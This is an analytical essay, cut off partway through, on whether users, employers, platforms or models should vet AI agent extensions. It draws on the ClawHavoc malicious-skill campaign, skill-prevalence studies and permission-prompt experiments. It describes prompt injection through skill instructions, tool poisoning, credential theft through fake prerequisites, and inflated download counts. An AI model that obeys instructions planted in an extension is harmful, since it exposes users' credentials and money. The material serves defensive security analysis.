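# Who should vet AI agent extensions: users, platforms or models

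## Agent extensions and who could check them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks by running commands, opening files, browsing the web and acting through accounts that its owner has connected. The agent host is the software around the model that turns the model's decisions into actions on a computer. Examples include Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that spread very fast in early 2026. A newly installed agent has only general abilities, so people add extensions for specific tasks, such as filing expenses or searching a particular database. Almost anyone can publish an extension, public directories list hundreds of thousands of them, and an extension can usually access whatever the agent can.

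So somebody ought to check these extensions. Some people would leave that to the user or the user's employer, others to the platform that runs the directory, and others to the AI model, which has to read the extension anyway. A fourth group would split the work among several parties with separate duties. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different extensions, dangers and meanings of "responsible" in mind.

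### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, holds a short header with a name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Some skills also include scripts for the agent to run. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, point out that skills run on the user's own machine with the user's privileges, and that the prose can do as much damage as the code. An agent might follow an instruction that a person would ignore, such as one to copy every email to a stranger. In the malicious skills they studied, 84.2% of the harmful elements were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in scripts.

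An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for requests between agents and tools. It can run on the user's machine or on the developer's. If it runs on the developer's, the user can't inspect the running code. Some agent hosts offer ready-made MCP links to popular services and call them connectors. "Plugin" is the loosest of these terms. It usually means a package that installs several things together, such as skills, an MCP server and scripts that the host runs automatically, so finding one part safe is little evidence that the rest is safe.

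Nearly all the published counts are for skills. For MCP servers, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and "tool poisoning" (harmful instructions planted in a tool's description) in 5.5%.

### One skill, from publication to action

Suppose a developer writes and publishes the folder for a skill that summarises YouTube videos. The developer is the first person who could check the skill and knows best what it is supposed to do. A conscientious developer can catch a leaked password or a sloppy script before anyone else sees it, but this check doesn't protect against a dishonest one.

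Next a directory lists the skill, and here the platform could check it. The platform's control depends on where the files are stored. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares three directories. ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, stores and distributes the skills itself. Skills.sh links to folders on the code-hosting site GitHub. It indexes a skill when somebody downloads it with the Skills.sh command-line tool, and the publisher needs no separate login. SkillsDirectory also links to skills stored elsewhere but moderates submissions. A platform that stores the files can withdraw them, while one that only links to them can delete the link, but the files stay online and may change without its involvement.

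The next step is installation. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as copying the skill's folder to where the agent looks for it. The skill then works inside the agent's session, with the files, network access and credentials the agent already has. The user could read the folder first, or an employer could allow only approved extensions on its machines. The maker of the agent host could show a permission screen, as phones do, but the skill format provides little information to display. Skill authors may list the tools a skill will use, but the list only removes confirmation prompts for those tools and doesn't stop the skill from using others. Of the 6,061 listings whose headers Pandey and colleagues could parse, only 770 declared anything, and 59% of those declarations understated what the skill could do. There may also be no user involved in installation,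 since *Security in AI agent platforms*, from the antivirus company ESET, warns that agents can choose and install harmful skills on their own.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. When a session starts, the agent reads only the header. When the user asks for something that matches the description ("what's in this video?"), it loads the full instructions, and it runs scripts only when the instructions call for them. Once the instructions are loaded, the model could check them against the user's request, which a scanner at the directory doesn't have, and refuse or raise the alarm. But the model is also supposed to obey the text it is checking, and prompt injection, text that gets an agent to follow someone else's instructions, exploits this.

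Finally, the agent acts. It fetches the transcript, writes a file and perhaps runs a program. This is the last stage at which a check can prevent damage. The host can ask the user to confirm the action or confine it to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what programs inside it can reach. An employer can watch for odd network traffic.

One company may hold several of these roles. Anthropic makes Claude Code, trains the models that run in it and published the skill format that other companies' agents now also use. If a skill misbehaves in Claude Code, the host maker and the model maker are the same company. In open ecosystems, different parties hold these roles. OpenClaw has its own directory but can run on other companies' models, and the publishers have no ties to OpenClaw or the model makers. The directory skillsmp.com neither hosts the files it indexes nor makes the agents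 that use them. When a skill misbehaves in such an ecosystem, each party can truthfully say that another was better placed to catch the problem.

### ClawHavoc

At the start of February 2026, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), an account written in the voice of Yomtov's OpenClaw assistant, lists 341 of the skills as malicious and attributes 335 of those to what looked like a single campaign. Yomtov validated each finding.

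The fake skills posed as tools that users wanted. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own. Their pages looked professional. Each of the 335 listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which is sold to criminals and collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and server login keys. On Windows it was a trojan that could record keystrokes. The other six skills worked differently. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, where users keep credentials, to an outside address.

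Few of the possible checks hindered the attackers, who had developed the malicious skills themselves. According to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish. The main campaign's malware was stored outside the skill folder, so even a user who read every line would have found only a plausible request to install something. Most people have installed software with less justification.

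VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), dated 2 February, also reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 in a directory that had grown past 10,700, and the security firm Antiy eventually counted 1,184. ClawHub responded by adding automated scans of published skills, as the research team Unit 42 (2026) describes. All of these figures count listings, and Koi did not report how many people installed a malicious skill and lost money.

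### Doing the check, paying for it, answering for the harm

"Platforms should vet extensions" can mean that platforms should inspect them, bear the cost of inspection, or compensate people when inspection fails. Different parties can take on each of these responsibilities. In ClawHavoc, Koi did the inspection and paid for it, although ClawHub ran the directory. Koi sells software that screens extensions, so the audit was also advertising, which is one way to fund work that benefits the public. This did not settle whether anyone owed compensation to people whose wallets the malware had emptied.

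Reviewing skills by hand is slow. When Liu, Wang and colleagues had two security researchers label 200 skills, each skill took 15 to 30 minutes. At that pace, one person would have needed roughly 700 to 1,400 hours, or four to eight months of full-time work, to review ClawHub at the size Koi found it. A few months later, Guo and colleagues put skillsmp.com at over 1.6 million skills. Automated checks are far cheaper. Holzbauer and colleagues had a language model compare flagged skills with the software projects around them for about one cent each. But such a check gives only a rough judgment, so a person still has to review what it flags, and honest developers lose time when a flag is wrong.

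The party that checks an extension need not be the one responsible if the check fails. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by Liu, Wang and colleagues, advises people to "install only from trusted sources" and to audit skills they don't trust. This advice leaves the checking, and the time it takes, to the user. Whether the user must also bear any resulting loss is a legal question that a warning doesn't necessarily settle.

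### Malicious, careless, or just powerful

A malicious extension has an author who means harm, like the weather tool that stole credentials. A careless one has an author who meant well but left a security flaw. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a study by the security company Snyk, found 34 ClawHub skills with passwords or access keys written into them, some of which developers had apparently left there by accident. A powerful extension may contain no mistake, but it does something that would be very bad if it went wrong. ESET (2026) describes Credit Claw, a skill that is risky because its whole purpose is to let an agent make purchases on Amazon and Shopify.

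Most skills are powerful in this sense. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from two directories and inferred what each skill could do from its contents. Seven in ten had at least one capability the researchers class as elevated. Half showed evidence that they could run system commands, and 13% that they could reach credentials. About one in twenty received a threat verdict. Human review of those verdicts was unfinished, so that figure includes false alarms as well as real threats.

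Malicious, careless and powerful skills need different remedies. The remedy for a malicious skill is to remove it and ban its author, and a careless one can go back to its author for repair. Removing a powerful skill would often remove the reason people wanted an agent, so it makes more sense to limit what the skill can reach or ask the user whether the job is worth the exposure. But all three kinds can look the same in the file. For example, a backup tool and a skill that steals data both read the user's documents and send them somewhere else, and they differ only in whether the user knew and agreed.

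### Why the published rates differ so much

Estimates of the share of skills that are bad range from about one in 600 to more than one in four, but the studies counted different things.

| Study | Result | Sample | What it counted | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) | All of ClawHub, around 1 February 2026 | Skills that deliver malware, open a backdoor or steal credentials | One researcher validated every finding |
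| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) | ClawHub to 3 February 2026, plus the 100 most used skills on skills.sh | Malicious payloads, such as malware installation and data theft | Scanner flags, then manual confirmation of only part of what the scanners flagged |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Harmful behaviour with signs of intent | Pattern filter, sandbox run, agreement of two reviewers |
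| ESET | Over 3,000 of almost 900,000 (0.3%) | "Popular repositories", March to May 2026 | Skills that its systems block as malicious, including some attack tools for security testers | Automated analysis, with no human confirmation of each case described |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 8,126 of 31,132 (26.1%) | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | At least one of 14 patterns, whether malicious, careless or potentially dangerous | Automated flags, with accuracy estimated on 200 hand-labelled skills |

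The 26.1% figure is the most often repeated and the least informative. Liu, Wang and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish malice from negligence or from code that merely could do harm. One of their 14 patterns is failing to specify a fixed version of a software library, which is poor practice but extremely common. They put 5.2% of skills in a high-severity group with patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". A month later Liu, Chen and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, ran the suspicious skills from the same two directories and confirmed 0.16% as malicious. The samples differ in size and date, but most of the thirtyfold gap between 5.2% and 0.16% must arise because the first study counted code that resembles an attack and the second counted only skills observed carrying one out.

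The 0.16% is too low, though, and the paper describes it as a lower bound. A pattern filter cut 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates, and only those were run, each for up to 60 seconds in a sandbox containing fake credentials. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two reviewers had to agree before one counted as malicious. The researchers then rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and judged that 1.9% were attacks they had missed and 93.2% contained "dormant triggers" that the short run had not set off. If the same shares applied to all the unconfirmed candidates and every one of those skills were malicious, which seems unlikely, the total would be around 4,000, or 4% of the sample, still far below 26%.

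Koi's and Snyk's counts differ even though both concern ClawHub in the same week. Snyk's detectors found at least one critical issue in 534 skills, but its researchers write that they did not have time to review everything flagged, so their figure of 76 covers only the skills they confirmed. Koi had recognised a template that hundreds of skills shared, which made confirmation much quicker. Koi's 12% is probably nearer the truth for ClawHub at that time.

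ESET's number has the opposite weakness, because it includes skills that may be harmless. ESET blocked one skill that scores videos and needs the user's access key for a Google service to do so. It said it was worried that the skill's developers could later change the instructions and steal the key. Many ordinary skills would count as malicious by that standard. ESET also blocked tools that security testers use for authorised work.

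False alarms can outnumber real detections. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the directories' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. They then took 2,887 cases that two other scanners had both flagged, looked at the surrounding software project in each, and found 15 still suspicious. That is 0.52% of the skills both scanners had flagged, not of all skills, and it excludes ClawHub, where there was no surrounding project to look at. *MalSkills* (2026), a detection study that covered seven directories, reports a better yield, with manual review confirming 400 of 620 flagged skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) covers a later dataset of 67,453 ClawHub skill versions, of which 206 (0.3%) carried a malicious verdict and 25,504 (38%) a suspicious one. Koc and colleagues decline to treat either figure as an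 estimate of prevalence.

Malicious skills come in batches, which creates a further problem that better scanners won't fix. One campaign supplied 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi counted, and one publisher supplied 54.1% of those that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and traced 81% to two accounts. The share of listings that are malicious therefore depends heavily on how many copies a few people upload that month and how fast everyone else is uploading. Koi's count more than doubled in two weeks, while the share fell from 12% to about 8%. The number of skills ESET blocked rose from roughly 600 to over 3,000 between March and May, while the share fell from 1% to a third of a percent.

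None of the five studies weighted skills by genuine installations, so their results don't measure how likely the next skill a user installs is to steal from them. The closest evidence is Snyk's analysis of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, in which its detectors found no critical issues. That is reassuring about the top 100, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against using popularity as a guide to safety, because download counts can be inflated and they had seen malicious skills with substantial download counts.

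## The case for users and their employers

One argument for letting users decide is that whether an extension is safe enough depends partly on facts that aren't in its files. A skill that can run any command is a small risk on a spare laptop with nothing on it, but a serious one on a computer somebody uses for banking. The owner of the machine knows what it is used for, which accounts the agent can use and how much work the extension would save. The people who run a directory don't know these things, and most people wouldn't want to tell them.

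A reviewer at a directory has to give all users the same answer about an extension, even when their risks differ. Credit Claw, the shopping skill that ESET called risky, is a bad idea for somebody whose agent has their main credit card. But somebody who gives the agent a prepaid card with $50 on it can lose at most $50, and may well think the convenience is worth the risk.

Many people in open-source software also distrust gatekeepers. A company that can refuse an extension because it's dangerous can also refuse one because it competes with the company's own product, and outsiders can't tell which reason was behind a refusal. Review also takes time, and many skills are written in an afternoon by people who would never have bothered to submit them for approval. Anyone can already publish code on npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages, without a person reviewing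 it first, and other programmers install it at their own risk. Malware sometimes turns up in both, but much of the world's software depends on them anyway.

The two researchers in Liu, Wang and colleagues' study needed 15 to 30 minutes to read each skill. At that rate, one person working full-time would take 200 to 400 years to read the 1.6 million skills on skillsmp.com, but a user who wants ten skills could read them in an afternoon. On this view, directory operators who admit they haven't read their listings are more honest than those who add a badge after a quick scan, because the badge may make users less careful.

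This arithmetic overstates the case for vetting by users, though. If a thousand people install the same skill and each reads it, they spend at least 250 hours on a job that one reviewer could do in half an hour. A directory also doesn't have to read everything, since it could start with the skills that people actually install. The volume argument therefore holds for the many skills with only a few users each, but not for the popular ones.

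Similarly, the argument from the user's knowledge is much weaker for malicious extensions than for powerful ones. Nobody wants a password stealer, so a directory that removes one isn't overriding anyone's preferences. Victims of ClawHavoc didn't know that the YouTube tool was a password stealer, and knowing how much money was in their wallets didn't help them find out.

### Who leaves the check to the user

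Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, took roughly this position when the first malicious skills appeared. Tom's Hardware, in *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*, relayed a count of at least 14 uploaded between 27 and 29 January 2026, disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing wallets. Steinberger replied on X that he had no team to verify uploads, and that either the directory could be shut down or people could use their brains when choosing skills. He was running a free project that had become famous within weeks, so this was a fair account of what he could do. But by 1 February the count had risen to more than 230, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), and ClawHub soon began scanning what people published.

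Judging a skill was also harder than it sounds, because the attackers had designed the fake ones to win users over. ThaiCERT compares the attack to ClickFix, a fraud in which the attacker persuades victims to install the malware themselves. OpenClaw gave users little help. VirusTotal points out that they had to sandbox the agent themselves.

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, also leaves vetting to users, though it has far more resources than Steinberger had. It released its agent host, Harness, as open-source software in August 2026. By early November, Harness had 1.54 million daily users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). Radar Digital's *DeepSeek Harness reaches 1.54 million daily users* (2026) adds that Harness had 35,000 plugins and that about 60% of active users had created or installed a third-party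 extension.

DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* advises people to install only plugins, MCP servers and skills that "come from trusted sources and have been reviewed", but it doesn't explain what makes a source trustworthy or who should do the reviewing. For plugins, DeepSeek links to a GitHub page of projects tagged "dsh-plugin", a tag that project owners add themselves. 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026), a Chinese guide to twelve plugins, describes an experimental Harness feature that also lets users add plugin indexes run by third parties and install from those. Users can therefore choose the directory as well as the plugin, and if they don't review a plugin themselves, quite possibly nobody has.

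The rest of DeepSeek's advice is sensible but hard for many users to follow. It recommends running Harness with limited privileges in a virtual machine or container (an isolated environment on the computer), keeping confidential information away from it, and requiring human approval before any operation that could make a significant change. A programmer can do all that. But DeepSeek also offers Harness for everyday office work, such as writing a sales report or summarizing project notes every Friday at 17:00. Somebody who wants help with slides has probably never set up a virtual machine, and an agent can't write a sales report without seeing sales figures, which may be confidential.

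Careful users weren't necessarily safe either. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 reported in *DeepSeek Harness 的插件体验短板* that Harness's strictest security setting did not stop an installed plugin from reading the user's API key, the credential that gives a program access to a paid model. Harness was a few weeks old and still a preview, but users who chose the strictest setting could reasonably have expected more protection. Plugins can also upload the user's data, and DeepSeek's *Data processing* (2026) leaves the handling of that data entirely to whoever provides the service, so a conscientious user has another privacy policy to read for each plugin.

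GitLab, whose software programmers use to store and test code, asks for something similar. Its *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* asks users to enable only trusted MCP servers, review the permissions each requests and the data it can reach, and regularly audit which ones are switched on. This is more reasonable to ask of GitLab's customers, who are mostly programmers. The official MCP Registry likewise leaves security scanning to others.

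Users can avoid strangers' extensions by having the agent write them instead. Harness has a "Creator mode" in which the agent writes a plugin on request, and in DeepSeek's demonstration it builds and installs a small timer in under five and a half minutes. This removes the risk of a malicious author, but somebody who asks for a timer in a chat window is unlikely to review its more than 650 lines of code.

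### What people do with permission prompts

All this advice assumes that people look at what they approve. Android phones once showed owners a list of the permissions an app wanted before they installed it, and owners could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The paper concluded that the warnings didn't help most users make correct security decisions, though a notable minority noticed the warnings and understood them reasonably well.

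That minority matters despite being small, because one attentive person can warn everyone else, as Yomtov did for ClawHub. But a warning only helps if someone at the directory acts on it, which is the platform's job.

A more recent test comes from Claude Code, which by default used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

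An approval rate doesn't prove much by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To find out how people respond to a harmful request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

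Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a model called a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether each action is acceptable. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught only six commands that the classifier let through, so adding a person as a second check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. Real users might do better than the testers, who had none of their own files at stake and may have correctly assumed that nothing bad could happen. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. These effects are unlikely to account for most of the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

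People seem no more careful in their own projects. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Almost half of users of the command-line version have written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and Anthropic considers many of these rules practically equivalent to allowing any command.

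Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how bad each outcome was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The rates also apply only to flagged sessions.

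None of these figures is about installing extensions. Fatigue should matter less there, because people install an extension only once. But an extension is much harder to judge. Anthropic's testers saw a single, clearly dangerous command, while someone vetting a skill may have to read several pages of prose and a few scripts that its author has deliberately made look harmless. And once the skill is installed, its actions come up for approval through the same prompts that people approve with little scrutiny.

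### Whether better prompts would help

Defenders of the user reply, reasonably, that the prompts are terrible. A shell command means nothing to most people, and software that interrupts them fifty times with harmless requests teaches them to click yes. If so, the 17% on Android and the 13.6% in Claude Code reflect bad design and don't show that users can't judge.

Some of Anthropic's own figures support this. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. So people evidently read some of what Claude Code shows them. But they probably reject most of these plans because they dislike the approach, not because they have spotted a danger. A user can easily see that a plan would change the wrong web page, but noticing that step four installs a fake prerequisite takes different knowledge, and a high rejection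 rate for plans is not evidence that users have it.

The timing results count against the simplest version of the reply, that constant interruption was the whole problem. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, before they got tired of clicking. Fewer prompts would help a bit, but most of the failure would persist unless the remaining prompts were also much clearer.

A clear prompt also needs accurate information, but Pandey and colleagues found that skills' own declarations are usually missing, and often understated when present. Most people would stop if they saw a useful prompt such as "This skill is about to send your tax return to a server you have never used before." But to show that message, the agent host must first work out which of several hundred actions deserves a warning, and that is most of the vetting.

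In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks risky actions, and Claude then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to requesting approval. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a company's customers depend on). This seems a better use of users' attention, because they get a few decisions that are worth some thought. But software selects those decisions, so the user is no longer the main check.

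Sandboxing reduces the need for permission prompts but creates work for users. Anthropic's engineers describe it as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure it for each new capability. Extensions usually add capabilities, so people who install many of them would constantly be reconfiguring the sandbox, and with each change they could allow too much access.

### Choosing by popularity

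People who can't judge an extension by reading it can go by what others think of it. The journalists at 智东西 did this when they picked their twelve Harness plugins, considering GitHub stars (which work like public bookmarks), attention on X and Reddit, and recommendations from well-known developers. Cui Tianyi, who leads the Harness team at DeepSeek, also recommended two of their choices, which had about 4,400 and 2,700 stars. His recommendation is useful evidence, more so than star or download counts, though recommending a plugin isn't the same as auditing it.

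The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated this on ClawHub in January 2026. He published a harmless skill and artificially inflated its download count to more than 4,000, and developers from seven countries then installed it. They had no good way of knowing it was harmless. 1Password's *From magic to malware* reported that one of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub was malware.

Faked download counts are a particular problem for user vetting, because users could make up for each other's limits by sharing information. A thousand people using a skill for months without trouble is evidence that it is safe, but on the skill's page they look the same as a thousand downloads by one person's script. Only the directory, which can see the accounts and connections behind the downloads, has much chance of telling them apart, so users who rely on each other also rely on the platform.

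### The employer as a better-equipped user

Most of these weaknesses shrink when the user is a company with a security team. The company still knows what it has to lose, and it can pay somebody to read the files. Such companies usually keep a list of approved extensions. When an employee asks for a new one, the security team finds out who publishes it, reads it, tests it in a sandbox and decides whether to add it. Software on employees' machines blocks anything that isn't on the list. One review serves the whole company, so employees don't each have to read the same files.

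Approval normally covers a single version. The team pins that version by recording which copy it reviewed, often with a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters a character. If the author publishes an update, the hash no longer matches and the team must review the new version. This also delays security fixes. Pinning can't prevent changes to code the employer doesn't hold, such as an MCP server running on its developer's machine or a program that an approved skill downloads from elsewhere.

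Agent hosts have started to provide the controls that this requires. In Claude Code, administrators can restrict which plugin marketplaces and MCP servers employees may use, and Anthropic documents a setting that turns on a plugin across an organisation. A team can also name a plugin in a project's shared settings, which turns it on in the sessions that colleagues start in that project. This is convenient when the plugin is good, but it lets one person decide for everyone, so teams need to review changes to the settings file as carefully as changes to the code.

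Harness lets employers customize more of the system, but it also gives them more to check. According to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026), a Chinese commentary on its release, IT departments often veto agents because the built-in sandbox breaks company rules. In Harness the sandbox is a plugin, so a company can replace it with its own private environment and connect its own identity and audit systems without rebuilding the rest. But the commentary also warns that a more open plugin system raises the cost of security review, compatibility testing and version management. A plugin also handles permission approvals, and a security team would want to examine any replacement for it very closely.

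Some employers have good reason to approve nothing. 1Password advises people not to run OpenClaw on a company device at all because, it says, there isn't yet a safe way to use it on a machine that holds company credentials. It tells employees who have already done so to stop work on that machine and contact their security team immediately, even if they see no sign of trouble. A total ban protects the company well as long as employees obey it, but the need for those instructions suggests that some employees don't ask first.

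Employees can tire of security checks and bypass them even when their company has a security team. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees and no longer depends on hand-written lists of allowed commands. Those lists didn't cover extensions, but lists of allowed extensions need the same sort of upkeep. A slow approval process also gives employees a reason to look for a way around it.

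Reviewing a skill takes about the same time however many people will use it, so a large employer spends little time per employee. If a company of Garner Health's size reviewed 40 skills at 15 to 30 minutes each, the work would take 10 to 20 hours, or one to two minutes per employee. A freelancer who wants the same 40 skills would also need 10 to 20 hours, would know less about what to look for, and would have to review the skills again whenever they were updated.

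Large customers also get more say over the agent host. When Anthropic announced the switch to auto mode on 7 August 2026, it left the old default in place for Enterprise customers so their administrators had time to review the change. Individual subscribers got the new default a week later, with a notice in the product. They could change it back, but nobody with security training reviewed the decision for them.

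Approved lists leave out freelancers, students, hobbyists, people at firms too small to have a security team, and anyone who runs an agent at home. The ClawHavoc attackers seem to have targeted such people, since few of their fake cryptocurrency tools and YouTube utilities would probably have been submitted for corporate approval.

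## The case for platforms

Freelancers, students and hobbyists who have no security team still share a directory. The case for platforms is mostly that having one reviewer read a skill for all of them saves work. Legal economists have a general version of this argument.

### The cheapest place to check

When several parties could prevent the same harm, the one that can do so most cheaply is the least-cost avoider. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the idea famous in his work on accidents, and argued that this party should bear the cost of accidents. Applied to extensions, the idea gives the duty to check to the party i with the lowest c_i + p_i × H, where c_i is the cost of its checking, H is the size of the harm, and p_i is the probability that the harm happens despite the check. The expected remaining harm, p_i × H, matters because a cheap check may prevent almost nothing, as when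 a platform looks only at a skill's name.

If 1,000 people each spend 20 minutes checking a skill before they install it, they spend 333 hours in total, whereas the platform could check it once in 20 minutes. To compare this time with the harm from malicious skills, assume that an hour of anyone's time is worth $60, one skill in 300 is malicious, a malicious skill costs each installer $1,500, and a check by either an installer or the platform catches half of the malicious skills. H is then $1.5 million, and p_i is 1 in 600 with a check and 1 in 300 without.

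| Who checks | Cost of checking | Remaining expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Each of the 1,000 installers | $20,000 | $2,500 | $22,500 |
| The platform, once | $20 | $2,500 | $2,520 |

On these numbers, a user who reads the skill spends $20 worth of time to avoid an expected loss of $5, so reading isn't worthwhile even for someone who catches every problem. This is a more charitable explanation than laziness for why people don't read skills. On the same assumptions, though, reading is worthwhile for someone who could lose more than $12,000, such as a person with a lot of cryptocurrency in a wallet on the machine.

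A thousand installers is a reasonable figure for a ClawHub listing. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 62.3 million downloads across 65,175 ClawHub listings on 22 June 2026, a mean of about 957 per listing and a median of 515. The number of people is lower, because some downloads are repeats or fakes. But in this example the platform's check is worthwhile once eight people install the skill, so the conclusion holds even if downloads far outnumber installers.

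The total amount of work is the harder problem. Checking 65,000 listings once, at 20 minutes each, would take about 21,700 hours, or a year's work for roughly twelve people. Updates would add to that, since two-fifths of the listings Xiong and Zhang counted had more than one version. By June 2026, OpenClaw was scanning thousands of newly published versions every day. Reading even 2,000 a day would take more than 80 people working eight hours each, seven days a week. A company of OpenAI's size could pay for that, but the foundation behind a free assistant probably couldn't.

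A platform could save time by reading the popular skills first. In Xiong and Zhang's data, the top 1% of listings received 21% of downloads, and one person could read those 650 or so in under six weeks. The top tenth received 47% and would take one person a little over a year. But even then, more than half of downloads would be of skills the platform hadn't read, and every malicious skill starts with no downloads, so this approach wouldn't protect its first victims. Software therefore has to do most of the checking, and the case for platforms depends heavily on how good that software is.

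The answer also changes with the kind of danger. Reading a powerful skill such as Credit Claw does little to reduce p_i, and the user can limit the risk most easily by choosing which card to connect. For a leaked password, the developer who left it there can usually prevent the harm most easily. For a malicious skill, it is strictly speaking the attacker, who could prevent the whole loss by not publishing. Since attackers ignore that duty and are hard to catch, it has to go to whoever can most easily carry it out and will actually do so. Platforms are good candidates when they can read the whole extension, but weaker ones for an MCP server that runs on its developer's machine.

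### What else a platform can do

A platform also sees many listings at once. *MalSkills* searched an archive of ClawHub's history and recovered 597 skills from publicly reported attacks. Removing exact copies left 100. The platform can compare hashes to find every copy of a bad skill within seconds and look up which accounts uploaded them, whereas someone who comes across one copy sees only one odd skill. Twenty minutes spent on one bad skill may therefore deal with six listings, a benefit that the table above leaves out. If attackers vary their copies, the platform needs a better method than comparing hashes.

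The platform can also act on what it finds. OpenClaw reserves the right to hide or delete listings, block installations, revoke publishers' access tokens and ban repeat or severe offenders, and doesn't guarantee a warning first. These powers are useful even when someone else finds the problem. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub's checks had not blocked, two of which installed password-stealing malware on Macs. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted all five skills. A user who found them could have avoided them and posted a warning, but not deleted them.

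Platforms can also make extensions easier to check by rejecting those that obstruct review. Anthropic rejects connectors in which a single tool both reads and changes data, because the developer should split it into tools that Claude can treat differently. It also rejects tool descriptions with hidden or encoded instructions. ClawHub rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, which one of its scanners can't yet inspect. Such rules lower the platform's c_i but make some extra work for developers. A single user can't influence developers this way and can only decide not to install an extension.

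### What Anthropic, OpenAI and ClawHub check now

Anthropic puts one of three labels on each connector. "Custom" means the user added it and Anthropic hasn't reviewed it. "Community" means Anthropic screened it before listing it but didn't review it in depth, and Claude reminds users of this before they connect. "Verified" means Anthropic tested the connector's tools for quality and compatibility, and it met the directory's policy at the time.

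Anthropic says the Verified label "isn't a security audit". Reviewers test whether each tool works. This shows whether a calendar connector can read a calendar, but is much less likely to show whether the developer keeps a copy of the appointments. The developer still operates the connector and can change its tools after the review. Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same access as those of a Verified one.

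New submissions go through an automatic scan for policy compliance and appear by default as Community connectors. Anthropic may then automatically select those it considers highly useful to Claude users for Verified review. This is close to reviewing the most popular connectors first, which fits the cost argument, but Anthropic's description gives no indication that it reviews dangerous connectors sooner.

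OpenAI requires more before it lists a plugin. It opened submissions in December 2025 for plugins, which it then called apps and which can contain skills, an MCP connection or both. Under OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, developers must first verify their identity as an individual or business. Software then checks the package and scans any skills. If the plugin has an MCP server, the developer must prove control of its web domain and let OpenAI scan its tools. Developers also give the review team a working test account, five cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it should not, and a video of it running. Rejected developers get a reason by email and can appeal.

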